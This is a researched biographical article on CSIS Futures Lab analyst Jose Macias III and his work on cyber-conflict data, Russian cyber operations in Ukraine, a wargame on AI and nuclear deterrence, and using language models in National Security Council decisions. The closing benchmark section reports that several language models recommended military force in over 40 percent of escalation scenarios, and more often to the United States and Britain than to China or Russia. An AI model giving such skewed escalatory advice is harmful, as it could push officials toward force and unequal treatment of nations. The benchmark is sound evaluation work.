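# Jose M. Macias III: career and research on conflict data and artificial intelligence at the CSIS Futures Lab

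## Education, government work and research on cyber conflict, to 2023

Jose M. Macias III is an associate fellow in the Futures Lab of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington. He uses statistics to study war. His CSIS staff page lists his interests as wars between and within states, great power competition and socioeconomic grievances. He works mainly in the programming language R, using regression (estimating how one quantity changes with others), machine learning on text, and mapping tools. He has also contributed to the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic effort to compile data on armed conflict, with work on the effects of US counterterrorism treaties in the Global South and Eastern Europe.

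CSIS, founded in 1962, describes itself as bipartisan and nonprofit in *Evolving Cyber Operations and Capabilities* (Lewis, Lonergan and colleagues, 2023). Its Futures Lab applies data science, artificial intelligence (AI) and wargames to security policy. In a wargame, people make decisions in an invented or simulated conflict. Many of the lab's games and reports concern deterrence, which means persuading a rival not to act by making the expected consequences too severe, and escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. The lab also uses Scale AI's Donovan platform to adapt large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and draft documents.

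Scale AI is also one of the ten funders listed on the lab's own page, CSIS's *Futures Lab*. The other companies are General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Meta and Gray Space Strategies. Three funders are US government agencies: the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Agency for International Development. The last two are the UN's International Organization for Migration and a foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York. Some of these funders have an obvious stake in what the lab studies. General Atomics and Lockheed Martin, for example, make weapons. But the list covers the whole programme, so it doesn't show who paid for any particular report.

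Benjamin Jensen and Yasir Atalan are among the colleagues who come up repeatedly in Macias's career. Jensen directs the lab. According to CSIS's *Benjamin Jensen*, he is also a professor at the Marine Corps University and an Army reserve officer, and he was senior research director of the US Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which worked on national cyber strategy. He joined CSIS in September 2021 to work on future war and wargaming (CSIS, 2021). CSIS's *Staff and Experts* lists Atalan as the lab's deputy director and data fellow. Doha Forum's *Yasir Atalan* describes his research on how AI agents might support defence and foreign policy decisions.

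*AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, lists Ian Reynolds as a non-resident postdoctoral futures fellow. His main job is now AI Policy Manager at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Stanford FSI's page *Ian Reynolds*. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on the history and cultural politics of bringing AI into US military decision-making. Several of the lab's 2025 pieces on language models and foreign policy, listed on CSIS's page *Ian Reynolds*, credit Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan but not Macias.

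### Education and government work

Macias took an associate degree in political science at Fullerton College, a community college in California. He then earned two bachelor's degrees, in political science and international relations, at the University of California, Davis. His courses there focused on the political grievances behind wars between states, civil wars and ethnic conflicts, according to *Jose Macias*, a profile from the Congressional Hispanic Caucus Institute. He also studied at the Universidad Nacional Autónoma de México in Mexico City and interned with two California state bodies, the Governor's Office of Planning and Research and the Strategic Growth Council.

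Macias turned to cyber conflict after graduation, as an intern at the US Department of Defense and Army Cyber Command, the Army's organisation for operations in computer networks. Macias worked there on a project that CSIS identifies as version 2.0 of the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset (DCID), a collection of publicly known cyber operations between pairs of rival states.

In 2021-22 he held a public policy fellowship at the Congressional Hispanic Caucus Institute, with Chevron as the named sponsor. It had two terms. He spent the autumn in the office of Senator Angus King, where he handled the cybersecurity legislation portfolio. The Pearson Institute's *Jose Macias*, an alumni profile from the University of Chicago, credits him with co-leading the effort to get the Defense of U.S. Infrastructure Act of 2021 through committee markup, the session in which a committee amends a bill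 and votes on it. He also looked for cosponsors and staffed meetings with interested groups. (Alumni profiles usually rest on what the alumnus supplies, so "co-led" is probably his own description of the job. And markup is an early stage, a long way from a law.)

He spent the spring term in CSIS's Strategic Technologies Program, doing open-source research for James Lewis, who ran it. By the time he started graduate school, Macias had worked on cyber conflict for the Army, a senator and a think tank.

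Macias took a master of public policy at the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy in 2024, specialising in data analytics. He was a fellow of the Pearson Institute, which studies how conflicts start and end, and he helped teach R to other students. He kept working at CSIS while he studied. His author notes and profiles there give his title as research assistant in 2023, research associate by June 2024, associate data fellow by November 2024 and associate fellow by early 2026. CSIS ran a crisis game on AI and deterrence in early 2023, while he was a student.

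### The Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Dataset

A new version of the dataset Macias had worked on as an intern came out in October 2022, just as he was starting at Chicago. Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2022) announced it in *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*, on the website of the Modern War Institute at West Point. Macias was the fourth of five authors and Jensen the fifth. The project began before Macias joined it. Two of the authors had presented a first version in 2012, and earlier releases supported books in 2015 and 2018. According to the Pearson Institute, Macias co-led a cyber incident coding project after it moved from Army Cyber Command to a Naval Postgraduate School research centre that Ryan Maness, the first author, directs. The same five people published a fuller article in *The Cyber Defense Review* in 2023, according to Seton Hall University's *Brandon Valeriano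 CV*.

Although states keep their cyber operations secret, Maness and colleagues argued that many become public anyway, and that a coder can record those by fixed rules. They counted only operations between states that were already active rivals. ("Dyadic" means "in pairs".) Each entry is one operation, which may include many separate attacks. The dataset excludes crimes and the independent actions of non-state groups, although one variable marks operations that a third party launched.

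For each operation, coders filled in more than twenty variables, including who carried it out, the target, method, objective and severity. They attached a news account and, new in version 2.0, a technical report, so that both the political and the technical identification had some support. Several groups collected the data in parallel. The team leads then checked each entry and tested whether coders applied the rules consistently.

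The severity scale has ten points. A one is probing, such as intercepting network traffic to see what is there. A four is a widespread intrusion into government, economic, military or critical private networks. A five is an intrusion into a critical network with an attempt at physical destruction, and a ten is an attack that directly causes mass deaths.

Version 2.0 contains 433 incidents from 2000 to 2020, up from 266 in version 1.5. The Modern War Institute article reports that 61 percent were espionage, 28 percent were simple disruption, and 10.7 percent were serious attempts to degrade the target's systems. The coders rated 115 incidents at level four, a few at five or six, and none higher. An information operation accompanied the intrusion in 22.4 percent of cases.

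Only 2.8 percent of incidents led to a concession, meaning that the target changed its behaviour in the way the attacker wanted, compared with 4.5 percent in version 1.5. Both percentages work out to about twelve incidents, so the number of concessions hardly changed even though the team added a net 167 incidents.

That looks like strong evidence that cyber operations are a poor way to coerce another government. Counting espionage as failed coercion understates the success rate, though, because most espionage doesn't demand anything from the target. Even if all twelve or so concessions came from the roughly 170 incidents that weren't espionage, the success rate would still be only about 7 percent. The data may also miss some concessions, because a government that gives in to a secret threat has good reason to hide it.

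Some US government personnel contributed to the project, and the authors conceded that they could not remove the resulting bias, only reduce it by being open about their standards. They included US operations, like all others, on the basis of public attribution.

Outside reviewers have worried more about the dataset's scope. In *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0* (2026), Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn compared thirteen cyber datasets and judged DCID methodologically robust, but warned that its focus on major states may underrepresent proxies such as criminal groups and politically motivated hackers. DCID also contains little on cyber operations inside civil wars. Their own database, which covers every kind of actor, attributes 74.5 percent of events from 2014 to 2025 to criminals and 13.2 percent to hacktivists. DCID therefore describes a small and unusual part of what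 happens on computer networks, but it is the right part for studying rivalry between states, as long as those states do their own hacking.

### Russian cyber operations in Ukraine

Commentators had predicted that Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 would bring a cyber war, and some thought network attacks might win Russia the conflict outright. *Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, by Grace Mueller, Jensen, Brandon Valeriano, Maness and Macias, compared these predictions with the record. CSIS published the paper in 2023 with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York.

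They started from the dataset. Between 2000 and 2020 it has 30 incidents between Russia and Ukraine, of which Russia initiated 28. None rose above level five and none won a concession from Ukraine. Against all its rivals together, Russia initiated 113 incidents and obtained one concession. The authors printed that rate as 0.088 percent. One in 113 is about 0.9 percent, so a decimal point has slipped, and anyone who quotes the printed figure understates the rate tenfold. (The argument survives the correction easily enough. One success in 113 attempts is still very few.)

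For the war itself, they collected 47 publicly attributed Russian incidents from 29 November 2021 to 9 May 2022, using Ukrainian government sources and Microsoft's reports. They reported a 75 percent increase in intrusions and a fall in average severity, both statistically significant. Disruption made up 57.4 percent of the incidents and espionage 21.3 percent, and Ukraine again made no concessions.

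If Russia had been using cyber operations to help its army, one would expect more attacks on Ukraine's military. Four of the 47 wartime incidents (8.5 percent) hit military targets, compared with three of the 28 incidents before the war (11 percent). Private organisations were the targets in 59.6 percent of wartime incidents, compared with 57 percent before. The authors found no statistically significant change, and concluded that cyber operations serve better for espionage and for preparing the ground than for direct use in large-scale combat. But a comparison of three military incidents with four could miss quite a large shift, so this result is much weaker than evidence that targeting stayed the same.

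The authors also summarised their results loosely. They wrote that Russia's methods did not shift, but reported that Russia had favoured espionage before the war and disruption during it.

The CSIS team quoted an opposing view from two NATO analysts, David Cattler and Daniel Black, who called cyber operations "Russia's biggest military success to date in the war in Ukraine". NATO researchers had also described attacks on command centres, logistics and emergency services as part of a "thunder run", a fast push meant to spread confusion and avoid a long war. Mueller, Macias and their co-authors replied that no thunder run had materialised, that Russia was in a long conventional war, and that the record showed no cyber effort matching the early claims.

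This is partly a disagreement about what to measure. *The Cyber Dimensions of the Russia-Ukraine War* (2023), from the European research group ECCRI, argued that Russia had used cyber operations on an unprecedented scale and that new reporting had weakened the early scepticism. The CSIS team could accept the point about scale, since they had found a steep rise themselves. But their claim was about effects, and even a very large number of intrusions can fail to move a front line.

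Other researchers reached conclusions about effects close to those of CSIS. Bateman (2022), in *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, concluded for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that the operations had apparently had little military impact. EuRepoC, a European project with its own database of incidents, judged in *One Year of Hostilities in Ukraine* that Russia had most likely not coordinated its cyber and conventional operations before 24 February 2022. Ukrainian figures for the first half of 2023, which Cybersecurity Help reported, resemble the CSIS result, with incidents up 123 percent and critical incidents down 81 percent. They are some evidence that the pattern continued after May 2022, when the CSIS sample ends, but they aren't fully independent confirmation because Ukrainian government sources also supplied part of that sample.

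The harder problem is that the authors assumed documented incidents are representative of unreported ones, which public records can't test. There is reason to doubt this assumption, because good espionage stays hidden, sometimes for a long time. In the SolarWinds operation, Russian hackers exploited a flaw in widely used software for most of 2020 without Microsoft or the National Security Agency noticing. A count that stops eleven weeks into a war will probably miss a lot of spying, which may partly explain the apparent shift from espionage to disruption.

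The main result has a similar weakness. The 75 percent rise is presumably from the weeks before the invasion to the weeks after it, because going from 28 incidents in 21 years to 47 in five months would be a far larger increase. Ukraine and Microsoft watched Ukrainian networks more closely once the war began. Closer monitoring finds more minor intrusions, which raises the count and lowers the average severity even if Russia's behaviour stays the same. More low-level harassment by Russia would explain the published pattern, but better detection would produce something like it too.

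Even if the pattern is real, its cause is uncertain, and the authors offered several possible explanations. Russia may have chosen restraint, or Ukraine's defences may have stopped the worst attacks. Companies including Microsoft and Amazon had helped Ukraine protect its networks and move its data abroad or into the cloud, and US agencies had supported its cyber defences since before the invasion. Russia may also have been saving its best tools for a direct conflict with the West, or have found missiles more dependable ("Why hack what you can destroy?" the authors asked). The clearest counterexample is the malware attack on the Viasat satellite network hours before the invasion, which temporarily cut more than 30,000 internet connections across Europe, though a senior Ukrainian cyber official said the attack had no significant impact in Ukraine.

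The paper made more confident claims about propaganda. It said that Moscow had successfully spread disinformation in the Global South to weaken support for Ukraine, and it described a possible future in which generative AI fills social media with deepfakes. It recommended that Congress charter a commission on the problem, and it also proposed tax credits or grants for companies that defend allied networks and a shared, anonymised pool of data on attacks. The analysis of intrusions used coded incidents and a severity scale, but the claims about propaganda relied on examples, such as Facebook pages linked to the Wagner Group in several African countries, with no measure of whether anyone had changed their mind. The paper acknowledged near the end that the extent to which people fall for such material is unknown. Macias returned to the spread of propaganda in 2026, with data on Iranian narratives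 on the social network Bluesky.

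## The crisis game on artificial intelligence and deterrence, 2023 to 2024

Macias and his colleagues could count real attacks for the Ukraine paper, but no comparable records exist of a crisis between nuclear powers that both rely on AI, so the Futures Lab simulated one. In early 2023 it ran two tabletop exercises (discussion-based wargames) with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security. Jensen, Atalan and Macias published the results in *Algorithmic Stability* (CSIS, June 2024). The Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the Carnegie Corporation of New York funded the work.

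The crisis game examined how AI and machine learning (AI/ML) would change decisions in a crisis once governments had built them into their armed forces, intelligence agencies and foreign ministries. Many earlier writers warned that automated weapons might start a "flash war", that planners might rely on recommendations they couldn't check, and that a rival's progress might upset the balance of power.

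Jensen, Atalan and Macias argued that nobody had really tested this literature's claims about escalation, which rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. They also argued that it tended to overlook the possibility that algorithms might make war less likely by reducing uncertainty. Theories of deterrence hold that restraint gets harder when each side knows little about the other's strength and resolve.

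### Design of the game

The players acted as the government of Green State, which had a treaty with a small ally, Orange State. Orange had a maritime territorial dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability, so either could retaliate after a nuclear attack. The lab adapted the game from Corcyra, an earlier exercise on cyber escalation, and used invented countries so that players would rely less on their opinions of the United States and China.

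The designers didn't have a team play Purple. They scripted its moves in advance so that it would keep escalating whatever Green did, and they didn't tell the players. Wargamers call this a 1.5-sided game. It lacks the real back-and-forth between two teams, but everyone faces the same provocations, so their answers can be compared.

The researchers randomly divided the players into two groups and sent them to separate rooms. Both groups received the same account of the crisis, the military balance and Green's objectives. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI/ML differed. The informed group knew Purple's capability, while the uninformed group knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them in making decisions.

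In round one, a crisis short of war, each player picked three responses from a menu of 24. The menu had six diplomatic, six informational, six military and six economic options, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6.

In round two, Purple fired 40 cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. Half got through, killing up to 20 Orange personnel and four Green advisers. Players now chose a military response and which part of Purple's battle network to hit. A battle network consists of a military's linked sensors, communications, data processing, decision-makers and weapons. The US armed forces are building one called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control.

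In round three, Purple attacked Green itself, still with conventional weapons, hitting intelligence satellites, early-warning radars, bomber airfields and ports. It threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck again. Players again chose a military response. In both military rounds, they also rated the level of escalation their choice risked, from 1 (none) to 6 (a large nuclear attack on civilians).

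### Results

Only one of the six main reported comparisons between the groups was statistically significant. By convention, this means chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 5 percent of the time.

| Comparison | Informed group | Uninformed group | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruments chosen, round one | Mixed | Mixed | No |
| Average escalation level, round one | Similar | Similar | No |
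| Part of the battle network to hit | Mainly decision-making and processing | Mainly weapons | No |
| Perceived risk, round two | Limited conventional retaliation | Limited conventional retaliation | No |
| Perceived risk, round three | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | Conventional strikes on nuclear forces | No |
| Strength of military response, round three | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes | Yes |

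In round one, both groups wanted diplomacy and more surveillance of Purple. According to the paper, no player used a single instrument of power and over 60 percent used multiple instruments, which is consistent only if "multiple" means three. Players worried that Purple's automated warning systems might mistake extra surveillance for preparation to attack. The informed group thought this unlikely, because an algorithm's training data would include many surveillance flights and very few wars. The uninformed group put more effort into diplomatic contact, hoping to find out what Purple's systems could do.

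The average escalation level hid a difference in how the two groups chose. Informed players chose the weakest signals, level 1, ten times, against four for uninformed players. They chose level 3 less often, 14 times (36 percent) against 23 (60 percent). The paper attributes this to informed players trusting Purple's AI to notice weak signals, while uninformed players probed harder to learn what they faced. But if the two averages really were close, the informed group's remaining choices must have been stronger than the uninformed group's, which would make its responses more spread out rather than milder overall.

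Once fighting began, informed players discussed attacking Purple's decision layer to slow the crisis and deny Purple the advantage of machine speed. The report is inconsistent about data processing, listing it among this group's preferred targets but also saying they wanted to spare it because data centres often share sites with civilian power and telecommunications. Uninformed players preferred to destroy weapons, which was quick and visible and didn't require them to understand how Purple made decisions. Some of them also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old information and giving worse advice.

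By round three, all the players agreed that the two states were at war. Informed players still kept their strikes limited to leave Purple's leaders and algorithms a way out. Uninformed players argued for "escalating to de-escalate", with a harder conventional strike that might persuade Purple to stop. The authors saw this as a possible new escalation risk, in which a state uses force to test a rival's AI because it doesn't know what the rival has.

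### Strength of the evidence

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, complained that most of the self-described analytic wargames they had reviewed lack adequate statistics and control groups. They added that small numbers of runs are normal in the field because games are expensive. The CSIS team did better than many, since it assigned players at random and gave everyone the same script, but 29 people is a very small sample for the conclusions the team drew.

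Researchers planning an experiment usually aim for 80 percent power, a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference that really exists. To compare two averages, *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives this approximation:

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here n is the number of people in each group, and d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of one person's answer from the average). With 29 players, each group has about 14, so d² = 15.68 / 14 = 1.12, and d is about 1.06. The exact figure for groups this small is slightly higher.

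The game could therefore reliably detect only large differences, of about one standard deviation or more. Reliably detecting a medium difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people in each group. With 14 in each group, the researchers would have had roughly a one in four chance of detecting it.

The groups may have been even smaller. The printed counts and percentages for round one imply 38 or 39 choices in each group. At three choices per player, that is about 13 players per group, or 26 in total, so three players seem to be missing, perhaps because they didn't complete the round.

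This matters most for the five comparisons without a significant difference. Halsey (2025) explained in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence* that a non-significant result is not evidence that there is no effect. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers have to decide what difference would be too small to matter, then show that their data exclude anything larger. Even if the two groups' averages had been identical, the 95 percent confidence interval from the CSIS data would have included differences of up to about 0.8 standard deviations in either direction.

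The players also talked to each other, so their choices may not have been independent, as the usual tests assume. One persuasive person arguing for restraint could have led several others in the room to choose it. If the 29 players were split into four rooms of about seven, and the room accounted for a fifth of the variation in their choices, they would provide about as much information as 13 people deciding alone. This weakens the significant result as well as the others.

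It also affects the split at level 3. The choices weren't independent, because each player made three of them after a shared discussion. If they had been, the gap between 14 and 23 would have been borderline, with a p-value (the probability of a gap that large by chance) between about 0.04 and 0.07, depending on the test.

The round-three result could also be a false positive. Across six independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 percent. The result may still be real, since it fits the probing in round one and the reasons players gave at the time, but another experiment of this size could easily fail to reproduce it.

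The researchers wrote that "varying levels of AI/ML capabilities had no observable effect on strategy", but they didn't vary the level. Both groups faced a rival with AI, and only their knowledge of it differed. A larger sample wouldn't fix this. To learn how AI affects a crisis, the lab would have needed a group whose rival had no AI.

Other researchers have varied the technology itself. In the US-China game described in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), teams of national security experts received an AI-enabled weapon with high or low accuracy and a crew with high or low training.

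The CSIS players also didn't use any AI. They made decisions about a rival's algorithms from a written briefing, so the game couldn't test whether people trust a machine too much when it advises them. In a tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (2023), on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, players expressed more confidence in human sources of advice than in machine ones. This is some evidence that people don't trust machines blindly, though they might behave differently under real time pressure.

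Jensen, Atalan and Macias conceded several of these points. They wrote that they had few observations and that age, gender and type of experience might have confounded the results. They wanted future games to include some rivals with no AI and some with more AI, as well as more players from outside the United States and from the general public, since experts are often wrong about change. They did not list the shared discussions or the number of tests as limits. They still concluded that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it, which the game can't establish.

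### Whether military AI is inherently escalatory

The CSIS authors based their case against the pessimists partly on human behavior. AI "does not pose risks on its own", they wrote, and the danger is more likely to come from how people interact with it during a crisis. They added that no senior leader was likely to hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis. A 2026 Atlantic Council report similarly argued that military AI creates no new kind of vulnerability but leaves more room for human error and miscalculation.

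A much larger game gives reason to doubt that last point. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, put 580 players into 115 teams and compared whole teams, which largely avoids the problem of shared discussion. Some teams had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's nuclear command system, some learned that their own system was vulnerable to one, and others were in both situations or neither. Many of the vulnerable teams responded by delegating nuclear launch authority to lower commanders, or even automating it. Like the CSIS participants, these were players in a game, but over half of them had at least fifteen years' professional experience.

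Schneider and colleagues also found that uncertainty made people more careful, and that overconfidence appeared more dangerous than fear. Teams that feared for their own command system often said this fear restrained them from using nuclear weapons. In the more intense of two scenarios, 21 percent of teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, compared with 11 percent of teams with both the cyber weapon and a vulnerability, and none of the teams without the cyber weapon.

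In the CSIS game, uncertainty was associated with stronger strikes. The two results could both be right, because doubting whether your own weapons will work is different from not knowing what the enemy has, and the CSIS players escalated only with conventional forces. If the results do conflict, the study with 115 teams deserves more weight.

The question remains unsettled in more recent writing. Zatsepina (2026) argued, using Russia as the main case, that AI disrupts nuclear deterrence by adding speed, opacity and bias to decisions. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, saw much hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence.

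Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who led the Pentagon's office for emerging capabilities policy from 2022 to 2024, set out both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He judged that the use of AI in nuclear forces was at too early a stage to support even a weak empirical claim. He used "strategic stability" to mean a balance in which neither side feels pressure to strike first.

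His first worry is early warning. There have been hardly any real nuclear attacks, so developers would have to train a warning system on simulated ones, and it might fail in unexpected ways. This is a good reply to the CSIS players who expected algorithms to treat war as rare, because simulated training data contains as many wars as its designers put in. In 1983 a Soviet warning system, which didn't use machine learning, reported an American attack. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a malfunction, but an officer who trusted the system more might have believed the report.

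AI could also help an attacker find the missile launchers and submarines that a state relies on for retaliation. It could speed up conventional war so much that leaders adopt riskier rules for launching nuclear weapons.

By contrast, Horowitz pointed out that armed forces want weapons that work and that they control. Even after a mobile launcher is located, it can move before the missile arrives. Faster detection might also give leaders more time to think. He expected people to trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and to judge it accurately only with experience. The risk is greatest in the early period of overconfidence.

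Horowitz put most weight on whether a state believes it could retaliate after a nuclear attack. States that doubt they could, such as North Korea or perhaps Pakistan, may be tempted by unreliable automation that a more confident state has little reason to risk. The CSIS scenario gave both rivals a second-strike capability, so it left out the states that worried him most.

The word "inherently" makes the pessimists' claim that AI is escalatory easier to attack, because AI probably isn't escalatory in every use. Horowitz's examples on both sides depend on who adopts it and for what. But the CSIS game is weak evidence even against this stronger claim, because players discussing every move in a room can't produce a flash war, in which machines act before people can stop them.

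### Recommendations

CSIS published three recommendations with the results. The researchers called for more experiments and told national security officials to "stop worrying about Skynet", the hostile AI of the *Terminator* films. They wanted the Pentagon to include allies and civilian departments such as State and the Treasury in its Global Information Dominance Exercises, which connect military commands through an AI-assisted network. They would then map how each department handles a crisis and where AI might help. The results came from only 29 players, so the call for more experiments is reasonable, but the advice about Skynet needed better evidence.

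They also asked the Department of Defense to do more campaign analysis, which combines history, wargames and modelling to study how a whole military campaign might unfold. The aim would be to learn how to protect one's own battle network and damage a rival's without losing control of escalation.

The last proposal was for arms-control talks on algorithms. The authors argued that limits on attacking the decision and processing layers of a nuclear rival's network may come to matter more than counting weapons. They feared that an attack might blind a rival and set off a "dead hand", an automated system for launching nuclear weapons like the one the Soviet Union developed. They suggested that American and Chinese officials discuss automation before a crisis over Taiwan, supported by unofficial dialogues and exercises. This is hard to reconcile with campaign analysis, because the Pentagon would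 be studying how best to attack the same systems that diplomats were trying to protect.

If ignorance of a rival's AI does lead to harder strikes, sharing information should help. Horowitz favoured modest steps of this kind, including an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement between the US and Soviet navies. He also proposed a commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, which Presidents Biden and Xi had endorsed in November 2024. But disclosure might expose a military's capabilities or help a rival improve its own. He also warned that states unsure of their ability to retaliate might refuse to give up automatic launch systems.

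## Language models in foreign policy, 2024 to 2026

In November 2024, Jensen and Macias proposed using language models in the US government's own decisions, whereas players in the crisis game had only read about a rival's AI. Their commentary, *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into the Next National Security Council* (CSIS), addressed the incoming team of Donald Trump, who had just won the presidential election. The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House body that coordinates foreign and defence policy across departments.

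Jensen and Macias complained that the NSC still ran on Word documents and PowerPoint slides, while analysts in private companies worked with live data. Within 30 days of taking office, a new president usually issues a memorandum on how the NSC will work. Trump took 8 days in 2017 and Biden took 15 in 2021. Jensen and Macias wanted the memorandum after Biden's to require a system of policy analysis built around AI.

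### The National Security Council proposal

Before the inauguration, the outgoing and incoming teams would together archive the records of the main foreign policy debates, especially decision memos and "summaries of conclusions", which record what officials agreed at a meeting. A team would then use a language model "optimized" on these records, alongside new intelligence estimates and open-source data, on a platform such as the military's Maven Smart System.

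When policy staff took up a problem, the model would summarise earlier debates about it and draft questions for them to ask departments. The answers would help the staff draw up a list of possible responses. Jensen and Macias wrote that the model would streamline this work but not replace the experts who do the analysis.

NSC staff would also build interagency playbooks, which are plans for using several departments' tools together. The model itself would generate policy options for these playbooks, using data on current programmes from departments such as State and the Treasury. Staff could also use the model to produce scenarios, then test the national security strategy against them in repeated tabletop exercises, revising the strategy as they went.

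Jensen and Macias gave one example, a single sentence on the war in Ukraine. They wrote that Trump's team could assess "systemic concerns in the Biden administration about escalation" and develop new options that would let Kyiv negotiate from strength. Staff might ask a model to find every meeting at which officials delayed or refused a weapon because they feared Russia's reaction. They could compare those fears with what Russia did once the weapon arrived, then ask the Pentagon, State and the Treasury what they could offer now. People would need weeks to search years of classified papers this way, but a model could probably do it in an afternoon.

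Learning something from the result is harder. If Biden's officials held back a missile and Russia did not escalate, their caution may have worked or may have been unnecessary, and the archive can't show which. Summaries of conclusions also reveal little about how a debate unfolded, since they mostly record where it ended. The example also seems to assume that the earlier team worried too much, and a model that staff ask for evidence of excessive caution will probably find some.

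The word "optimized" doesn't specify how the model would use the archive. Engineers might tune the model by training it further on the documents, which would shape its answers in general, or they might leave it as it is and have it look up relevant papers for each question. Lookup suits the summarising job better, because the model can cite the memo it used and an official can check it. Lookup also makes secrecy easier to manage, because software can block files that the user isn't cleared to see, while it is hard to remove a file from a model already trained on it.

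### Adoption by late 2026

There is no public sign that the NSC had built anything like this by late 2026. In June 2026, Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden memorandum. The order lets agencies customise models where an ordinary commercial product won't do. In it, Trump told the heads of defence, energy, national intelligence and the National Security Agency to start joint exchanges of data and models within 120 days. State and the Treasury, whose data the playbooks were supposed to use, are not among the organisers. The published text contains nothing about a model built on NSC records, though Trump also ordered a classified annex.

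The State Department's chatbot, StateChat, had more than 62,000 users by June 2026, according to Executive Gov. It is approved only for sensitive but unclassified data, which excludes most of what Jensen and Macias wanted to archive. ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*, a negotiation aid that the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training is still testing, is closer to their idea because it applies old records to present problems. It draws on diplomats' oral histories and on *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the State Department's published documentary history, rather than on the previous administration's secret records.

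WBGO's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?*, an NPR report from May 2025, describes Strategic Headwinds, a similar program that the Futures Lab built for Ukraine. Jensen told NPR that the lab had trained a model on hundreds of peace treaties and on news articles about each side's negotiating position to look for areas of agreement. The program covers part of the Ukraine example, but it uses public documents and doesn't include what American officials argued about in private.

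Trump's reported use of AI is very different from what the proposal describes. *TIME*, as quoted by Goddard (2026) in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots*, reported that in December 2025 he spent hours questioning Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured President Nicolás Maduro. According to an official who was present, Grok's answer was that many would probably celebrate. Trump ordered the capture the following month, people did celebrate, and he reportedly concluded that Grok was ingenious. One correct forecast is little evidence of good advice, and in this account Trump consulted the chatbot directly, without an archive or policy team as an intermediary.

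In October 2026 two senior House Democrats, Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, asked the White House how it preserves the president's conversations with a chatbot (Wilkinson 2026, *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*). They argued that the president's questions and the chatbot's answers fall under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, which makes a president's official records public property. This also matters for the archiving step, because if officials now consult models before they decide, an archive of memos alone will miss part of the reasoning.

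### The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark

Four months after the proposal, the lab published a benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, to test how ordinary language models handle foreign policy. Three CSIS researchers (Jensen, Reynolds and Atalan) and four Scale AI employees wrote the paper, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025). Macias was not an author.

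Experts wrote 400 scenarios, 100 in each of four domains. The escalation scenarios were about whether a state should use force, and the intervention scenarios were about whether it should commit resources to a crisis elsewhere. The cooperation scenarios covered joining, breaking or enforcing agreements. In the alliance scenarios, the model chose between balancing against a rising power and an alternative such as siding with it.

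The researchers wrote each scenario with an "Actor A" and an "Actor B", then substituted real countries, which produced 66,473 questions. In one, a state has declared a border treaty void and its neighbour insists that the matter is closed. The model must advise the state either to accept this or to send troops into the disputed area. The instructions allowed only a single-letter answer.

The researchers tested seven models. When the choice was between force and no force, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B each chose force more than 40 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. Some country combinations appeared far more often than others, so the researchers calculated a rate for each scenario and averaged the rates. The effective sample is therefore 100 escalation scenarios, regardless of how many country names are used in them. For a rate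 of 40 percent, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points either way, well below the gap between the most and least forceful models.

The models differed by a statistically significant amount only in the escalation domain. Differences in the other domains were smaller, and every model favoured cooperation and balancing. The escalation results also depended on how the choice was worded, and Gemini mostly chose to threaten force when that was offered as a third option.

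The models also gave different advice to different countries. Gemini, Llama 8B and Qwen2 recommended force to the United States and Britain more than half the time, while no model recommended it that often to China, Russia or India. The pattern largely held when the researchers kept only scenarios common to all five countries, so it doesn't come from giving the United States more warlike scenarios. The researchers suggested that the type of government might explain the difference, but India is a democracy and was advised to use force less often.

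Calling these tendencies "biases" is a little strong, because the test has no right answers, as Jensen and colleagues acknowledged. Advising force 45 percent of the time might be reckless or sensible depending on the scenarios. Stefan Heumann, of the Berlin think tank Agora Digital Transformation, raised a related objection when he told NPR that the Munich agreement of 1938 looked like de-escalation and ended in catastrophe. Another weakness is that the models had to choose from a fixed list, while a human adviser would usually be free to suggest something else. In one case a model proposed renewed diplomacy, which wasn't on the list, then picked a threat as the least bad option, and the researchers recorded a threat.

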